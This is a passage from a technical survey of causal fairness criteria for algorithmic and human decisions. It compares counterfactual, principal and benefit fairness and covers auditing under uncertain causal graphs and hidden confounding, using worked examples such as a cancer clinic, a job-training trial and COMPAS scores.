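Counterfactual fairness can't be kept unchanged under this reading, because causal models that fit the same records equally well can imply different counterfactuals for the same person. Silva describes its purpose more modestly, as a filter on which information in a person's features a prediction may use. Silva compares the path-specific version to overriding the protected attribute on a job application and carrying the change through to only part of the application. This makes the criterion sound less like a claim about the life a person would otherwise have had, but the designer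 still needs a causal model to decide what the filter should remove.

### Which criteria need race to be a cause

Nilforoshan and colleagues divide causal criteria into those based on a hypothetical change to the protected attribute and those based on a hypothetical change to the decision. The objections mainly concern the first kind.

| Criterion | Does it survive Holland? | Does it survive Hu and Kohler-Hausmann? | Does it survive Kasirzadeh and Smart? |
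|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Only if race is shorthand for features that could have been different | Doubtful, since it assumes that the other equations stay the same when race changes | Only if designers justify which features change |
| Path-specific fairness, forbidding only the direct path | Yes, if the attribute is a signal such as a name | Yes, as a test of the signal, but not of race in isolation | Yes, if the auditor specifies the signal |
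| Path-specific fairness, forbidding longer paths | Only for features that could have been different | No, if those features are part of the category | Only if designers justify which features change |
| Demographic parity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principal fairness and benefit fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Principal fairness and benefit fairness involve a hypothetical change only to the decision, such as interviewing someone whom the company turned down. Holland would count that change as a treatment. Both criteria use race only to sort people into groups, as demographic parity does.

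Someone still has to sort people into groups, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that this requires a view of what the groups are. Suppose a company interviews 40 of 100 promising applicants who describe themselves as Black, and 40 of 100 who describe themselves as white. Recruiters perceive 60 of the Black applicants as Black and interview 18 of them. They perceive the other 40 as white, along with all 100 white applicants, and interview 22 of those 40. The interview rates are equal if applicants are grouped by their own descriptions, but if they are grouped by the recruiters' perceptions, the rates are 30% for Black applicants and 44% for white applicants.

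## Fairness among the people a decision would help

An organisation can avoid imagining people with another race or sex by comparing them according to what its own decision would do for them. In the cancer clinic described earlier, D is 1 for a patient who has surgery, and Y is 1 for a patient who survives for two years. Combining the two potential outcomes gives four types of patient:

| | Would survive without surgery, Y(0) = 1 | Would die without surgery, Y(0) = 0 |
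|---|---|---|
| Would survive with surgery, Y(1) = 1 | Survives either way | Responder |
| Would die with surgery, Y(1) = 0 | Harmed | Dies either way |

Statisticians call these types principal strata. The clinic's decision doesn't change a patient's type, only which of the two outcomes happens.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed counterfactual predictive parity and counterfactual equalized odds. Principal fairness comes from Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Plecko and Bareinboim added benefit fairness and causal benefit fairness. For the clinic, the criteria are:

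- Counterfactual predictive parity: P(Y(0) = 1 | D = d, A = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | D = d, A = 1). Among patients the clinic turns down, the same share of men and women would survive without surgery, and likewise among patients it operates on.
- Counterfactual equalized odds: P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 1). Men and women who would die without surgery have it at the same rate, and so do men and women who would survive without it.
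- Principal fairness: P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, Y(1) = y', A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, Y(1) = y', A = 1). Men and women of the same type have surgery at the same rate.
- Benefit fairness: P(D = 1 | τ = t, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | τ = t, A = 1). Men and women with the same estimated benefit have surgery at the same rate.
- Causal benefit fairness: the same equation as benefit fairness, but with an adjusted benefit, τ_C, in place of τ. Men and women have surgery at the same rate if they would benefit equally once the clinic removes any effect of sex that it considers unfair.

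Coston and colleagues wrote their criteria for a risk tool's predictions, but here D replaces those predictions. Nilforoshan and colleagues use versions with Y(1) instead of Y(0), which suit a college better because it wants to know who would graduate if admitted.

### Why observed outcomes can mislead

Ordinary equalized odds compares predictions with what happened, which depends partly on who got help. Coston and colleagues give the example of exam tutoring that clashes with girls' sports practice. Suppose there are 20 boys and 20 girls, half of each group would fail without a tutor, and everyone with a tutor passes. Because of the clash, only the 10 boys at risk get one. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags 10 boys and 10 girls. All the boys then pass, so half of them look like false alarms, while none of the girls who passed do. An auditor who looked only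 at exam results would conclude that the model was biased against boys, even though all its predictions about who would fail without a tutor were correct.

Correcting that apparent bias can do harm. The researchers simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk of a bad outcome. Treatment cut the risk by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group got it, compared with 40% of the other. Before the correction, people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment had an average risk score of 0.50 in both groups. Adjusting the scores to equalise the observed error rates lowered that average to 0.42 in the group that had received more treatment and 0.36 in the group that had received less. An agency that used the adjusted scores would be more likely to overlook people at risk in the group it had already treated less often.

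The same problem affects real records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. A model of observed outcomes treated many families as low-risk because an investigation had helped them. If the county investigated half of all calls, this model would miss nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, while a model of the risk without investigation would miss 27%.

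To evaluate such a model, the researchers estimate each case's outcome without investigation as

μ₀(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − μ₀(X))

Here μ₀(X) is the predicted outcome without investigation, and π(X) is the estimated chance that workers investigated. Averages of this quantity are right in large samples if there is no hidden confounding and either μ₀ or π is right. The model of untreated risk looked inaccurate in different ways for Black and white families when it was compared with observed outcomes, because workers investigated Black families more often. This racial difference did not appear when the model was compared with the estimated untreated outcomes.

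Coston and colleagues also explain why counterfactual fairness doesn't suit these decisions. A girl may be likely to fail because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school based its decision on how she would have done as a boy, it might refuse her the tutor she needs. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) makes the same objection about child welfare, where the danger to a child is real even if it would have been different had the child been of another race.

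### One potential outcome or both

Counterfactual equalized odds uses only the outcome that would occur without the intervention. Imai and Jiang argue that fairness should depend on what the decision changes, which requires the outcomes both with and without the intervention. In their example, a judge decides which arrestees to detain before trial. The table shows how many people the judge detains in each of two groups.

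| When the arrestee would commit a new crime | Detained in group 1 | Detained in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| Only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Never | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |

Detention rates are equal in every row, so the judge satisfies principal fairness. But among everyone who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 people in group 1 (66%) and 160 of 260 in group 2 (62%), which violates counterfactual equalized odds. The rates differ because a larger share of these people in group 1 would offend even if detained, and the judge detains such people more often than those who would offend only if released.

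The two criteria would coincide if nobody could commit a crime in detention, but Imai and Jiang report that some people in their data did. Coston and colleagues have a practical reason to use only the untreated outcome, because child-welfare agencies must respond to the children in greatest danger, regardless of how much an investigation would help them.

If both groups contained the same mix of types, principal fairness would imply demographic parity and ordinary equalized odds. Imai and Jiang think such matching groups are rare, because past discrimination affects people's circumstances and therefore their types. Principal fairness also depends on which outcome is considered, so a judge may treat groups fairly with respect to new crimes but not missed court dates.

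Principal fairness can also conflict with counterfactual fairness. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, a feature X runs from 0 to 1, and people with higher values are more likely to belong to the group with A = 1. X is unrelated to people's types. A cut-off of 0.4 for everyone selects 84% of that group and 36% of the other. This rule is counterfactually fair because changing A would not change X or the decision. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 for the group with A = 1 selects 36% of each group, which satisfies principal fairness but makes the decision depend directly on A.

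### Why benefit fairness and principal fairness conflict

The clinic's rule of operating on everyone with severity above 1/2 satisfies benefit fairness. We can use the example's equations to calculate how well the rule meets the other criteria.

| What the auditor compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients turned down: share who would survive without surgery | 43% | 46% |
| Patients who would die without surgery: share who have it | 78% | 28% |
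| Responders: share who have surgery | 87.5% | 50% |
| Patients with an estimated benefit above 1/6: share who have surgery | 100% | 100% |
| Patients with an estimated benefit below 1/6: share who have surgery | 0% | 0% |

The clinic operates on seven-eighths of the men whom surgery would save, but only half of the women. It knows how severe each patient's cancer is, but not which patients are responders, those whom surgery would save. At severity w, a fraction w/3 of patients of either sex are responders, so even among the sickest patients only one in three is. Because men are sicker overall, male responders have an average severity of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for female responders. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore misses a much larger share of the female responders.

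Plecko and Bareinboim contrast the clinic's situation with one in which an all-knowing oracle identifies 100 male and 100 female responders. The clinic has time for 100 operations, so it treats 50 of each. (Their equations actually imply twice as many male responders as female ones.) An oracle would remove the conflict that otherwise forces the clinic to choose, because every responder would have a known benefit of 1 and the clinic could treat male and female responders at equal rates.

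The clinic could equalise treatment rates among responders, at 72% for each sex, by setting a severity cut-off of about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. But it would then turn away a man with severity 0.6, whose chance of survival surgery would raise by 20 percentage points, and operate on a woman with severity 0.4, whose chance it would raise by 13 points.

These cut-offs still don't satisfy principal fairness, which also requires equal rates among patients who would survive either way and among those who would die either way. For any rule based on severity and sex, the surgery rate among patients who would die either way is a weighted average of the rates among responders and among patients who would survive either way, with responders weighted 11% for men and 5% for women. Men's and women's rates can therefore match in all three types only if the rate is the same in every type. Responders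 would then be no more likely than anyone else to have surgery, and the clinic would save no more people than a lottery would. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a lottery satisfies both counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness, and they prove that even the best rules under such criteria are almost always Pareto dominated.

### What a clinic owes to people it cannot tell apart

Plecko and Bareinboim argue that a clinic is responsible only for acting on what it can know. A man and a woman with the same severity have the same chance of being a responder, so the clinic should treat them alike. It would be hard to explain to the man with severity 0.6 that he can't have surgery because other men, whom nobody can identify, are already getting their share of the surgeries.

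A woman who will die without an operation could argue that she needs it as much as any man does. Kallus and Zhou draw on a theory of fair distribution in which people have a claim to help if they would benefit from it. Groups can differ in how often the people who would benefit get help, partly because the recorded features predict benefit better in some groups than in others, and the organisation usually chooses which features to record. But Kallus and Zhou concede that, since nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, the best guess about a person's claim is the estimated effect for people with the same features.

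Benefit fairness offers little protection when a test works in only one group. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, half of whom are responders, and treatment harms nobody. A blood test identifies every responder in the first group but cannot distinguish responders from non-responders in the second. The estimated benefit is therefore 1 for responders and 0 for non-responders in the first group, and 0.5 for everyone in the second. A clinic that has 50 places and maximises benefit gives them all to the first group's responders. This satisfies benefit fairness, because no two patients from different groups have the same estimated benefit, yet none of the second group's responders get treatment. Equalising treatment rates among responders would mean treating only a third of them in each group, or 33 responders instead of 50. A better test for the second group would help its members without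 reducing the number of responders treated.

A gap among responders is therefore useful as a warning that the clinic may need better information about one group. Requiring the clinic to close the gap in today's decisions can force it to pass over people with a better chance of being helped. Benefit fairness has a different weakness. A rule that treated only the patients who would gain least could satisfy it, and Plecko and Bareinboim themselves call it a minimal requirement.

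### Removing an unfair part of the benefit

Treating people alike when they would benefit equally may not be enough if the benefit itself reflects discrimination. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore propose causal benefit fairness, which again requires counterfactuals about the protected attribute. The clinic first splits the gap in benefit between men and women into direct, indirect and spurious parts. In the example, the entire gap of 11 percentage points arises through severity. If the clinic considers that path unfair, it calculates how much each woman would have benefited if her severity had been what it would have been were she a man.

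This requires an assumption about individuals, namely that each woman would keep her rank. The adjusted benefit of a woman with severity w is then

τ_C(w) = ⅓ √(1 − (1 − w)²)

A woman with severity 0.4 is sicker than 64% of women. A man who is sicker than 64% of men has severity 0.8, so the clinic raises her estimated benefit from 13 to 27 percentage points to match his. It then applies a single cut-off to men's actual benefits and women's adjusted ones. With the paper's cut-off of 25 percentage points, the clinic would treat only seven-sixteenths of each sex, too few to fill every place. Filling them all requires a cut-off of about 23.6 percentage points.

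Plecko and Bareinboim also describe an alternative that uses the actual benefits but limits the gap in surgery rates between men and women. With a limit of 20 percentage points, the cut-offs on benefit are 0.21 for men and 0.12 for women. If both methods treat the same number of men and the same number of women, they pick the same patients, unless the adjustment changes how patients rank within each sex.

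The table compares the rules for 500 men and 500 women. The last column shows how many more people survive than without any surgery.

| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | Male responders treated | Female responders treated | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on actual benefit | 75% | 25% | 88% | 50% | 125 |
| Gap limited to 20 points | 60% | 40% | 75% | 69% | 122 |
| Equal rates among responders | 57% | 43% | 72% | 72% | 120 |
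| One cut-off on adjusted benefit | 50% | 50% | 65% | 79% | 116 |
| Lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83 |

This adjustment is odd in the clinic example, where it compensates women for early diagnosis as if that had been a disadvantage. The case for it is stronger in the earlier example of employers who reject foreign job-seekers even after a training course. If the course adds 10 percentage points to a citizen's chance of work and 4 to a foreigner's, an agency could rank foreigners as if they would also gain 10. But the employers would still discriminate, so each course place moved from a citizen to a foreigner would reduce expected employment by 0.06 jobs.

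Plecko and Bareinboim tried the method on the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors had put 10.6% of them on a ventilator, and the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for men than for women. At every level of estimated benefit, measured by blood oxygen, women were less likely to get a ventilator. Giving the same number of ventilators to the patients with the largest estimated benefits would reduce the gap to 0.9 points. Removing the direct effect of sex on the benefit would reduce it to 0.7. These estimates adjust for only a few features, such as age, breathing rate and a score for organ failure. Doctors see much more, so hidden confounding could explain part of the result.

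### Why nobody can count responders

To check principal fairness, an auditor needs to know how many people of each type there are. Kallus and Zhou prove that even data from a perfect experiment generally can't determine these numbers. Suppose 60% of a group find work after a course and 50% find work without it. Both columns below give counts per 100 people that fit these results.

| Type | If the course harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
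|---|---|---|
| Responders | 10 | 50 |
| Harmed | 0 | 40 |
| Find work either way | 50 | 10 |
| Find no work either way | 40 | 0 |

The average effect of 10 percentage points is only the difference between the share of responders and the share harmed. Responders could make up anything from 10% to 50% of the group. (Plecko and Bareinboim give an upper limit of 60%, but that would mean the course harmed 50 people, when only 40 were out of work after taking it.) The true share of responders could also differ between groups, so the gap between the groups' shares isn't identifiable either.

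The problem disappears if the course never harms anyone, an assumption called monotonicity. The conditional treatment effect then equals the share of responders among people with the same features. Let r₁ be the share of a group that the rule serves and τ₁ their average effect, and let r₀ and τ₀ be the same quantities for everyone else in the group. Then

Share of responders served = r₁τ₁ / (r₁τ₁ + r₀τ₀)

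Share of non-responders refused = r₀(1 − τ₀) / (r₀(1 − τ₀) + r₁(1 − τ₁))

In the clinic, the men who have surgery gain 25.9 percentage points on average, and men as a whole would gain 22.2. The share of male responders whom the clinic treats is therefore 0.75 × 0.259 / 0.222, which is the seven-eighths found above.

Data can refute monotonicity, the assumption that the help harms nobody, by showing that the average effect is negative for some type of person, but can't confirm it. Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for many forms of help. Training could still harm a few people by taking up time in which they would have found a job, and surgery can kill. Plecko and Bareinboim add that even if monotonicity held, it often wouldn't help the clinic, because knowing how many responders there are doesn't reveal who they are. In their example, surgery harms nobody and the two criteria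 still conflict.

For cases where monotonicity may fail, Kallus and Zhou derive bounds. The auditor chooses the largest share B of people with any given features whom the course might harm. That share also can't exceed the share who would find work without the course, or the share who would fail to find work with it. Let h₁ be the average of the resulting limits among people the rule serves, and h₀ the average among the rest. The share of responders served then lies between

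r₁τ₁ / (r₁τ₁ + r₀(τ₀ + h₀)) and r₁(τ₁ + h₁) / (r₁(τ₁ + h₁) + r₀τ₀)

Suppose a rule offers a course to half of a group. That half gains 4 percentage points on average, and the other half would gain 1. If the course harms nobody, the rule serves 80% of responders, the people the course would help. If the course might harm up to 2% of the people in either half, the rule could serve anywhere from 57% to 86% of responders. With the same possible harm but average gains of 40 and 10 points, the range would be only 77% to 81%. Such audits are therefore much more informative for programmes with large effects.

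### The French job-training trial

Kallus and Zhou applied these bounds to the French job counselling trial mentioned earlier. The average effect was 0.023, so if the programme harmed nobody, 2.3% of people were responders. If it harmed 2%, the share would be 4.3%, nearly double.

The researchers estimated each person's effect with a causal forest on half of the data and audited the resulting rankings on the other half. They repeated this with 50 random splits. For each possible cut-off, they compared French and foreign job-seekers, women and men, and people under and over 26.

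| Groups | Responders who would get a place | Non-responders who would get a place |
|---|---|---|
| French and foreign | Little or no gap | Rates may differ considerably |
| Women and men | Little or no gap | Men may get places more often |
| Under and over 26 | Older people get places less often, by as much as 10 percentage points | Rates may differ considerably |

The bounds on the rates for responders were wide, as expected with such a small average effect. The clearest finding was that the ranking was more likely to put a young non-responder above an older responder than the reverse. The researchers didn't keep age, sex or nationality as features, but they did keep years of experience and number of children, both of which are related to age.

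Kallus and Zhou regard gaps among responders as more serious when the decision offers help, because people in one group more often miss out on help that would have worked for them. Gaps among non-responders mean that people in one group more often get help that would not work for them, which can also seem unfair when places are scarce.

The bounds allow for possible harm, but not for errors due to chance, which matter when effects are this small. The analysis also ignores regional differences in the chance of assignment to the programme, and it measures the effect of being offered a place, whether or not the person took part.

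### Later audits

Other researchers use experiments to test whether new information makes human decisions fairer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) examines a risk score that US judges can consult when deciding whom to release before trial. For each type of arrestee, the paper measures the largest gap between groups in the judges' decisions, with and without the score. The score makes decisions fairer for that type if it narrows the gap.

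Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, used a similar approach in the Netherlands, where teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each pupil. Pupils then take a national test. If the score points to a higher track, the teacher must consider raising the recommendation but can refuse. The researchers compared pupils who just reached the required score with pupils who missed it by one point, assuming that such a small difference is due to luck. Their data cover 197,527 pupils who could in principle have moved up.

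Responders here are pupils who would complete a higher track only if a teacher recommended it. Letting teachers raise their recommendations increased the share of responders recommended for the higher track by at least 6 percentage points. It also sent at least 7% more of the pupils who would finish in the lower track regardless of the recommendation to a track they wouldn't complete. Ichino and colleagues judge the policy worthwhile unless one gives unreasonably high weight to the harm of switching tracks.

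The policy also made recommendations fairer. Without it, teachers were less likely to recommend the higher track to immigrant responders than to native ones, and less likely to recommend it to poorer responders than to richer ones. Access to the test scores raised the disadvantaged pupils' relative chances of being recommended. These findings come from pupils near the required score and may not hold for those far above it. They also depend on the assumption that reaching that score affects graduation only through the teacher's recommendation, although the main results held under alternative assumptions.

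Auditors who can't run an experiment may still be able to check one of the two conditions of counterfactual equalized odds. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) estimate how often people who would fare badly without treatment actually get it. They learn the untreated risk from records that predate the treatment. Suppose these records suggest that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so the doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed it, or 44% to 56%, however they chose whom to treat.

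Recorded features can narrow such bounds. If 30 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 30, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. But if 27 of the patients who would die and 27 of those treated are among 30 patients with a known risk factor, at least 24 patients who needed treatment must have received it, so the rate is at least 80%. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also uses bounds, to audit the COMPAS reoffending score for counterfactual fairness.

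Byun and colleagues applied their method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, and found racial inequity in who received it. Unrecorded factors could explain the gap only if they had a stronger influence than important recorded ones. The result depends on the assumption that untreated patients with the same features were equally at risk before and after the drug became available, which is demanding for a disease whose variants kept changing. The researchers chose not to audit treatment rates among responders, because that would have required much stronger assumptions.

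## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or incomplete

An auditor needs a causal graph to test a rule for counterfactual or path-specific fairness, and competent people can disagree about which graph is right. Reversing a single arrow can change whether the rule passes.

### Where graphs come from

Many auditors ask experts to draw the causal graph. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) had two experts independently propose the direct causes of the outcome for an audit of credit decisions and mark which arrows were acceptable. The experts' agreement score was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

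Experts can't consider every possibility. Ten variables already allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, as Valério and colleagues point out. Causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that fit the data. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, sort most of them into three families:

- **Constraint-based** algorithms, such as PC and FCI, test which variables become independent once others are held fixed, and keep only graphs that match the results. FCI also allows for hidden common causes.
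- **Score-based** algorithms, such as GES, look for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit and penalises extra arrows.
- **Algorithms with extra assumptions**, such as LiNGAM, require, for example, linear effects and background terms that don't follow a bell curve.

Binkytė and colleagues tested causal discovery algorithms on 100,000 simulated records with six variables. PC, FCI and GES found all seven links but left three without a direction. More records wouldn't have helped, because reversing some arrows and adjusting the strengths of the effects can produce exactly the same data. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when its assumptions held, but produced a wrong one when the background terms followed a bell curve.

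### One rule, two verdicts

Suppose an employment agency has records of 100 citizens and 100 foreigners. Of these, 80 citizens and 40 foreigners hold a language certificate. In both groups, 70% of certificate holders found work, compared with 30% of those without one. The agency plans to give a training place to anyone with a certificate.

Once we know whether someone has a certificate, nationality reveals nothing more about their chance of work. The data therefore link nationality to the certificate and the certificate to work, with no direct link between nationality and work. Since finding work came last, two graphs remain if there are no hidden common causes:

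| Graph | Possible reason | If the foreigners had been citizens | Is the rule counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate → nationality → (no further effect); certificate → work | People need the certificate to become citizens | 40 would still hold a certificate | Yes |
| Nationality → certificate → work | Citizens get free language classes | 80 would hold a certificate | No |

Under the second graph, at least 40 of the 60 foreigners without a certificate would have got a place if they had been citizens. In the terms of the standard graph, the certificate is a confounder in the first case, which makes the 40-point gap in places entirely spurious. In the second case it is a mediator, so the gap is entirely indirect.

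A cautious designer could use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect in any of the remaining graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) develops this method. In a simulation with ten variables and graphs learned by GES, the method had an average unfairness of 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a model that used every feature. With the true graph, unfairness fell to zero. In the agency's case, the method would rule out the certificate and leave nothing to base decisions on.

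*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces what a designer has to know by grouping variables and learning only the arrows between groups.

### How much the algorithms disagree

Binkytė and colleagues ran four causal discovery algorithms on the Broward County court records, using race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. PC and FCI drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. The estimated total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points. The estimated indirect effect through age and sex was 9.6 points when the graph showed race affecting both, but −6.4 points when the arrow between race and age was reversed.

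That change of sign is less alarming than it looks, because neither race nor age causes the other. The two are probably associated because of who ends up in court records. The same problem affects the researchers' results on US census incomes, where the indirect effect of sex through age and marital status ranged from −0.3 to 18.4 points, partly depending on whether the graph had sex affecting age. Background knowledge can rule out such graphs. The disagreement about direct arrows is more serious, since most people consider the direct path unacceptable.

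Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared causal graphs from four algorithms with an expert's graph, using data on 299 heart-failure patients. The best algorithm found 10 of the expert's 27 links. The direct effect of sex on death was −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under the graph from FCI, one of the four algorithms. But the standard deviation under the expert's graph was more than 39 points, so chance could easily explain the change of sign. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard, because it relies on one person and some literature, and it contains loops, which most causal methods don't allow.

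### Auditing with many graphs at once

Valério and colleagues audit a classifier under many graphs instead of choosing one:

1. The auditor states restrictions, for example that nothing else on record affects race.
2. A discovery algorithm runs on many random resamples of the data, usually 100.
3. Each run produces a set of graphs that fit equally well, and the auditor keeps them all.
4. For each graph, the auditor fits the equations, changes everyone's protected attribute and runs the classifier again.

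Every graph on the list counts equally, so a resample that leaves several edges undirected has more influence than one that determines their directions, which is hard to justify.

The researchers measure disagreement about an arrow that appears in a share p of the graphs as

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 0 if the arrow is always or never there and 1 if it appears in half of the graphs. The paper averages it over all arrows. For unfairness, the paper reports the positive switch rate, the share of negative predictions that become positive when A changes, and the negative switch rate, the share of positive predictions that become negative.

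The table shows the positive switch rate for one classifier, a logistic regression, on simulated data with two features.

| Restriction | Average switch rate | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| Neither feature affects A | 58% | 50% to 67% |
| A doesn't directly affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

The last two ranges are fairly narrow, but they can't both be right. A narrow range means only that the graphs allowed by a restriction lead to similar results, and the restriction could still be wrong.

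The researchers also used 6,150 Broward County records to train three classifiers that predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that no other recorded variable affects race, age or sex. Changing white defendants' race to Black turned 27% to 42% of low-risk predictions into high-risk ones, depending on the classifier. The opposite change turned 28% to 39% of high-risk predictions into low-risk ones. For each classifier, these percentages varied by less than 5 points across causal graphs.

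With no restrictions on the causal graph, the audit of the census data found no clear unfairness but a great deal of uncertainty. When the researchers assumed that nothing else affects sex, age, race or native country, the audit found clear unfairness to women. Average disagreement about arrows also rose under this assumption, from 0.50 to 0.67, so graphs can differ in many arrows and still lead to the same verdict.

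### Common causes that nobody recorded

Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes. In the agency's case, a hidden common cause, such as growing up in the country, could explain all the data. Suppose 100 of the 200 people grew up there. All of them have the certificate, and 75 are citizens. Of the other 100, 25 are citizens, and a fifth of the citizens and a fifth of the foreigners have the certificate. That again gives 80 citizens and 40 foreigners with certificates. In this scenario, nationality and the certificate don't affect each other, so the agency's rule is counterfactually fair.

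Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) represents a hidden cause as a correlation between the background terms of two features. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues first build a predictor that is fair if the correlation is zero. They then assume a nonzero correlation, refit the equations and compute the average squared difference between each person's actual and counterfactual predictions. Experts can judge whether a correlation large enough to make this difference unacceptable is plausible. With more than two features, they search for the combination of correlations, up to a set limit, that makes the difference largest.

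On the law-school data, the fair predictor's unfairness rose quickly for small correlations and changed little between 0.1 and 0.9. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of UK health-service staff. In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers measured an ordinary predictor's unfairness by its distance from the fair predictor, not by how much its own predictions changed.

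A hidden cause of two features may do no harm to fairness. Suppose grades are G = 70 − 10A + E and test scores are G + F, where A is the protected attribute and E and F capture other influences. Coaching raises both grades and test scores, so F is on average half of E. An analyst who ignores coaching would predict test scores as 1.5G − 35 + 5A. A student with A = 1, E = 4 and F = 10 has a grade of 64 and a test score of 74, which is 8 above the predicted 66. With A = 0, the same student would have a grade of 74 and a test score of 84, also 8 above the prediction. The analyst has misjudged the effect of grades on test scores, but a predictor based on the gap between actual and predicted scores would still be fair because changing A doesn't change that gap.

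The same cancellation occurs with the curved equations in the paper if the analyst fits them without penalising large coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues used such a penalty, so their curves may mostly reflect how they fitted the model. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial rise.

A hidden cause that also affects the protected attribute, or is associated with it, is more dangerous, as the agency's case shows. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for this. Their method bounds the direct, indirect and spurious effects when a hidden cause can change a person's odds of belonging to a group by at most a factor of Γ. Applying their formulas to the agency's records gives these bounds:

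| Γ | Chance of being a citizen, depending on the hidden cause | Possible effect of citizenship on the share with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40 points |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 15 to 55 points |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 0 to 60 points |

The effect could be zero once Γ reaches 3, the same strength that growing up in the country has in the example. An auditor can ask experts whether a cause that strong is plausible, which is easier to judge than a correlation between background terms.

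Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to keep the largest possible effects small. In one simulation, the direct effect was between 6 and 14 points for an ordinary network and between 0 and 1 for theirs. On a survey of US prisoners, the ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so this test can't confirm that the bounds hold.

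Causal graphs can also leave out how the data were produced. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 data sets that fairness researchers often use. Every one had at least one of three faults: the recorded outcome was a poor stand-in for the real one, some people were missing from the data, or the organisation's other decisions affected the outcome. About 60% had all three. Realistic amounts of these faults often made the range of possible values for a fairness measure too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the measure least affected.

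### What the bounds on COMPAS scores show

Rho and colleagues used bounds to audit the COMPAS score. They learned a set of possible graphs with FCI, then used background knowledge to narrow the set to one. Their method assumes no particular form for the equations, but it requires every recorded variable to have a limited number of values. They reduced each variable to two values, such as age over or under 30 and whether the score was above 5.

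A hidden cause could take infinitely many values, so trying every model would be impossible. The researchers prove that a limited number of values is enough to represent both the data and the effect of interest. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. The method then draws thousands of models that fit the data, computes the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

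The table splits the gap in the share of people with high scores into three parts, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Whole gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other defendants | 25 | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to 32 |
| Men and women | 6 | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 |

The causal effects of race are zero because the graph has no causal path from race to the score. Counterfactual fairness therefore holds automatically, and the spurious part must equal the whole gap. The range of 23 to 28 points is the observed 25-point gap with statistical uncertainty. The paper interprets it as the increase a non-Black defendant would face if they had been Black, but in this graph changing someone's race wouldn't change their score.

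Omitting the path from race to criminal record is questionable. The paper's own introductory example includes it, because judges may treat the same act more harshly if the defendant is Black. Valério and colleagues allowed such arrows but no hidden causes, and found large effects of race. The two audits examine different predictions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But both conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers explain the association between race and criminal records.

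The bounds for age and sex are too wide to draw many conclusions from. For people over 30, being older appears to directly lower the score. The estimated direct effect of being older ranges from −24 to 0.1 points for people under 30, and from −0.4 to 9.8 for everyone together. Both ranges include zero, so even the direction of these effects is unclear. The true worst-case ranges could be wider, because the data can't distinguish between some of the models, and how often the method draws each one depends partly on its starting assumptions.

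An auditor can still draw conclusions from such an analysis that hold under stated assumptions. For example, if race affects neither criminal records nor the score directly, the score is counterfactually fair, even though Black defendants are 25 percentage points more likely to get a high score.

### What an auditor can report when the graph is disputed

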